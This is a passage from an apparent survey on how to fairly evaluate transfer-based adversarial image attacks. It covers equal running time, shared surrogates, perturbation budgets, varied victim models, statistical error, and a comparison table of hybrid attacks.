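Wang and colleagues warn in their benchmark that inadequate baselines can lead to wrong conclusions, and stopping a baseline early is an easy way to weaken it. To see how much early stopping matters, Suya and colleagues re-ran 11 transfer attacks, all built on I-FGSM. For targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201, they first extended the usual 40 steps to 100, then gave every attack 30 minutes per batch of images.

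Most of the attacks improved with more steps. MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, rose from under 20% success to nearly 80% when it ran long enough. That longer run still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM, a more elaborate attack. MIDI-FGSM was slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but better after the same amount of time because each of its steps took about half as long.

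Results on the surrogate are a poor guide to when to stop an attack. In these tests, success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the victim kept rising. But against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogate's loss continued to rise. Running every attack for as long as possible can therefore also be unfair. It is better to choose each attack's stopping point on a separate group of models, then use that stopping point on the victims.

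Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at equal running time instead of equal step counts. Running time depends on the hardware, while operation counts ignore how much work can run in parallel. PGDTransfer, for example, takes hardly any longer with five random passes per step than with one. It's best to report running time, operation counts and peak memory.

### Giving every attack the same information

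Some hybrids beat their baselines partly because they have access to more models. ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses gradients from surrogates to choose its search directions, originally beat Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates by running a transfer attack first, then using Square Attack only on the images that had failed to fool the victim.

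| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. TREMBA also learns from four surrogates, so the same combination would be a natural baseline for it.

The type of surrogate matters as well as the number. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models attacks as a game in which the attacker chooses both an attack and a surrogate. Allowing defended surrogates as well as undefended ones raised the expected loss of accuracy by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.22 points on ImageNet, where the loss about doubled. A test that uses only undefended surrogates can therefore considerably underestimate transfer attacks. A comparison should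 give every attack the same surrogates and include more than one type, since a poor choice weakens some attacks much more than others.

Training data is another form of attacker knowledge. A gradient attack needs only the image and a pretrained surrogate, whereas a generator may have been trained on tens of thousands of pictures similar to the test images. Suya and colleagues therefore classify attacks by how much data they use and how closely it matches the victim's training data. They found that none of the 164 attacks they surveyed used plentiful data from a source that overlapped only partly, or not at all, with the victim's data. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. They also recommend varying the amount of training data. Shahgir and colleagues do not report such a test for SPARK, so it is unclear whether a smaller training set would produce an equally useful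 generator.

### Perturbation size and saved images

A common pixel budget prevents an attack from succeeding more often simply by changing the image more, but only if the limit is strict. LTA's penalty let it exceed the nominal limit of 16 levels, as its peak signal-to-noise ratio showed. Attacks without a pixel budget have to be compared at a common level of image quality, and their ranking can depend on how quality is measured. Among the eight attacks from ResNet-50 in *Latent Transfer Attack*, DiffAttack ranks seventh by signal-to-noise ratio and first by LPIPS. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, and preferably also ask people to judge the images.

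Even a strict limit of 16 levels may be too generous for untargeted attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a perturbation this large can cause errors in many models just by damaging the picture, without exploiting a shared weakness, so their main test allows only 4 levels. They also use targeted attacks at 16 levels, since general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks at 4 levels are uninformative because most of them almost never transfer.

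One proposal is to divide an attack's transfer success rate by its success rate when it optimises directly against the victim. If an attack fools a robust model on 40% of images directly and on 20% by transfer, the normalised rate is 50%. This helps distinguish poor transfer from a victim that is hard to fool even directly. Papers should also report the ordinary transfer rate, because two very low success rates can give a high ratio.

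Wang and colleagues recommend in their benchmark that images be saved as files before testing. This matters most at small budgets, because rounding changes a pixel value by up to half a level, which is an eighth of a 4-level budget but a thirty-second of a 16-level one.

### New classes, photographs and architectures

When SPARK is used alone, its success rate falls on ObjectNet, which shows why a generator needs to be tested on a different dataset as well as on unseen classes.

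Victim models need similar variety. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) re-tested 12 optimisation-based attacks on 18 models, spanning convolutional networks, transformers, spiking networks and dynamic networks. Spiking networks pass signals as discrete pulses, and dynamic networks adjust their computation to the image. The tests used 5,000 photographs and a budget of 16 levels.

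The ranking of attacks often changed with the type of victim model. LinBP and SGM, for example, both change how gradients flow backwards through the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP had a higher success rate than SGM on the convolutional network VGG-16 (91.5% vs 85.4%), but a lower one on the transformer ViT-B/16 (9.5% vs 13.4%). A test on convolutional networks alone would have favoured LinBP. Rankings also changed with the perturbation budget.

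An average success rate can hide how many models each image fools. The average is the same whether an attack fools half the models on every image or every model on half the images. Yu and colleagues also counted how many of the 18 models each image fooled. The highest average was 9.49 models, including the surrogate. The best attack fooled all 18 models on 5.56% of images, and no attack from a convolutional surrogate did so on more than 1.22%. They claim in their abstract that no single example transfers to all popular models, but their own results contradict this.

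They also report that targeted attacks almost never transferred. But if these attacks ran for the same 40 steps as the main tests, they probably stopped too early, since Zhao and colleagues got much better results by running such attacks for 300 steps. Both this re-test and the one by Suya and colleagues show how easily rankings can change, but neither included a generator or a hybrid built on one, so we can't tell from them where hybrids would rank.

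Suya and colleagues recommend that evaluations include robust victim models, targeted attacks and small budgets, partly because good attacks all score about the same on easy tests. Almost every attack they tried had a success rate close to 100% against standard models when given a large enough budget. Against an adversarially trained model, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

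### Sampling error

If an attack succeeds on a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 images and a 50% success rate, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points either way. With 100 images, the standard error is 5 points. A difference of two or three points between attacks tested on separate sets of 1,000 images could easily be due to chance.

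Running both attacks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Shahgir and colleagues did this for SPARK and used McNemar's test, which considers only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds. On 3,000 pairs with Gemma 4 as the victim, SPARK's gain at 300 steps was 6.7 ± 1.8 points. Treating the two results as independent would have widened the margin to 2.4 points. Six victim models tested on the same 1,000 pairs do not provide 6,000 independent results, because an image that is hard to attack on one model is often hard on others. Adding images therefore improves precision more than adding models.

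These intervals leave out other sources of variation. When Shahgir and colleagues evaluated the four-pass generator a second time, its success rate fell from 53.4% to 53.2%, which they attribute to randomness in the victims' captions. Retraining the generator could produce a larger difference, but they report only one result for each design. The tests of LTA also used a single random seed.

The threshold for success can also change the apparent gain. With the five-encoder attack on familiar classes, SPARK's gain in success rate was smaller under the more lenient judge because fewer failures remained to turn into successes. The gain in average similarity score was nearly the same under both judges (0.029 and 0.028), so average scores are useful alongside success rates.

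### The hybrids side by side

Only three of the eight hybrids below have been tested alongside both an optimisation-based attack and a trained generator. Xue and colleagues, for example, compared TRAIL only with other unrestricted attacks. Of the three tests, only SPARK's also ran the hybrid's own generator alone with the same surrogates and budget. A pretrained diffusion model is not an attack by itself, so hybrids that use one also need to be compared with a separately trained attack generator and with a control that runs the diffusion model without optimisation.

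| Hybrid | What it optimises for each image | Training beforehand | Gradient steps per image | Budget | All three kinds tested together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, then PRAFAttack | Pixels, from a generated start | Generator for each budget | 50 to 600 | Strict, 8 or 16 levels | Yes |
| TREMBA | Generator's latent code | Generator for each target class | None; about 1,200 queries in a targeted test | Strict, about 8 levels in the main tests | No |
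| LTA | Autoencoder's latent code | None | 150, each with four transformed copies | Penalty at 16 levels, often exceeded | No |
| DiffAttack | Noisy latent | None | 30, each through five denoising steps | None | Yes, but with different budgets |
| AdvDiffVLM | Path from noise to image | None | About 200, each with four encoders | None | Yes, in a later test |
| TRAIL | Denoising network's weights and sampling path | None | 100 weight updates and about 360 guidance steps | None | No |
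| Diff-PGD | Pixels, through a purifier | None | 10 | Strict, 16 levels | No |
| PGDTransfer | Pixels, through a purifier | None | 40, each with five random passes | Strict, 4 levels in the main test | No |
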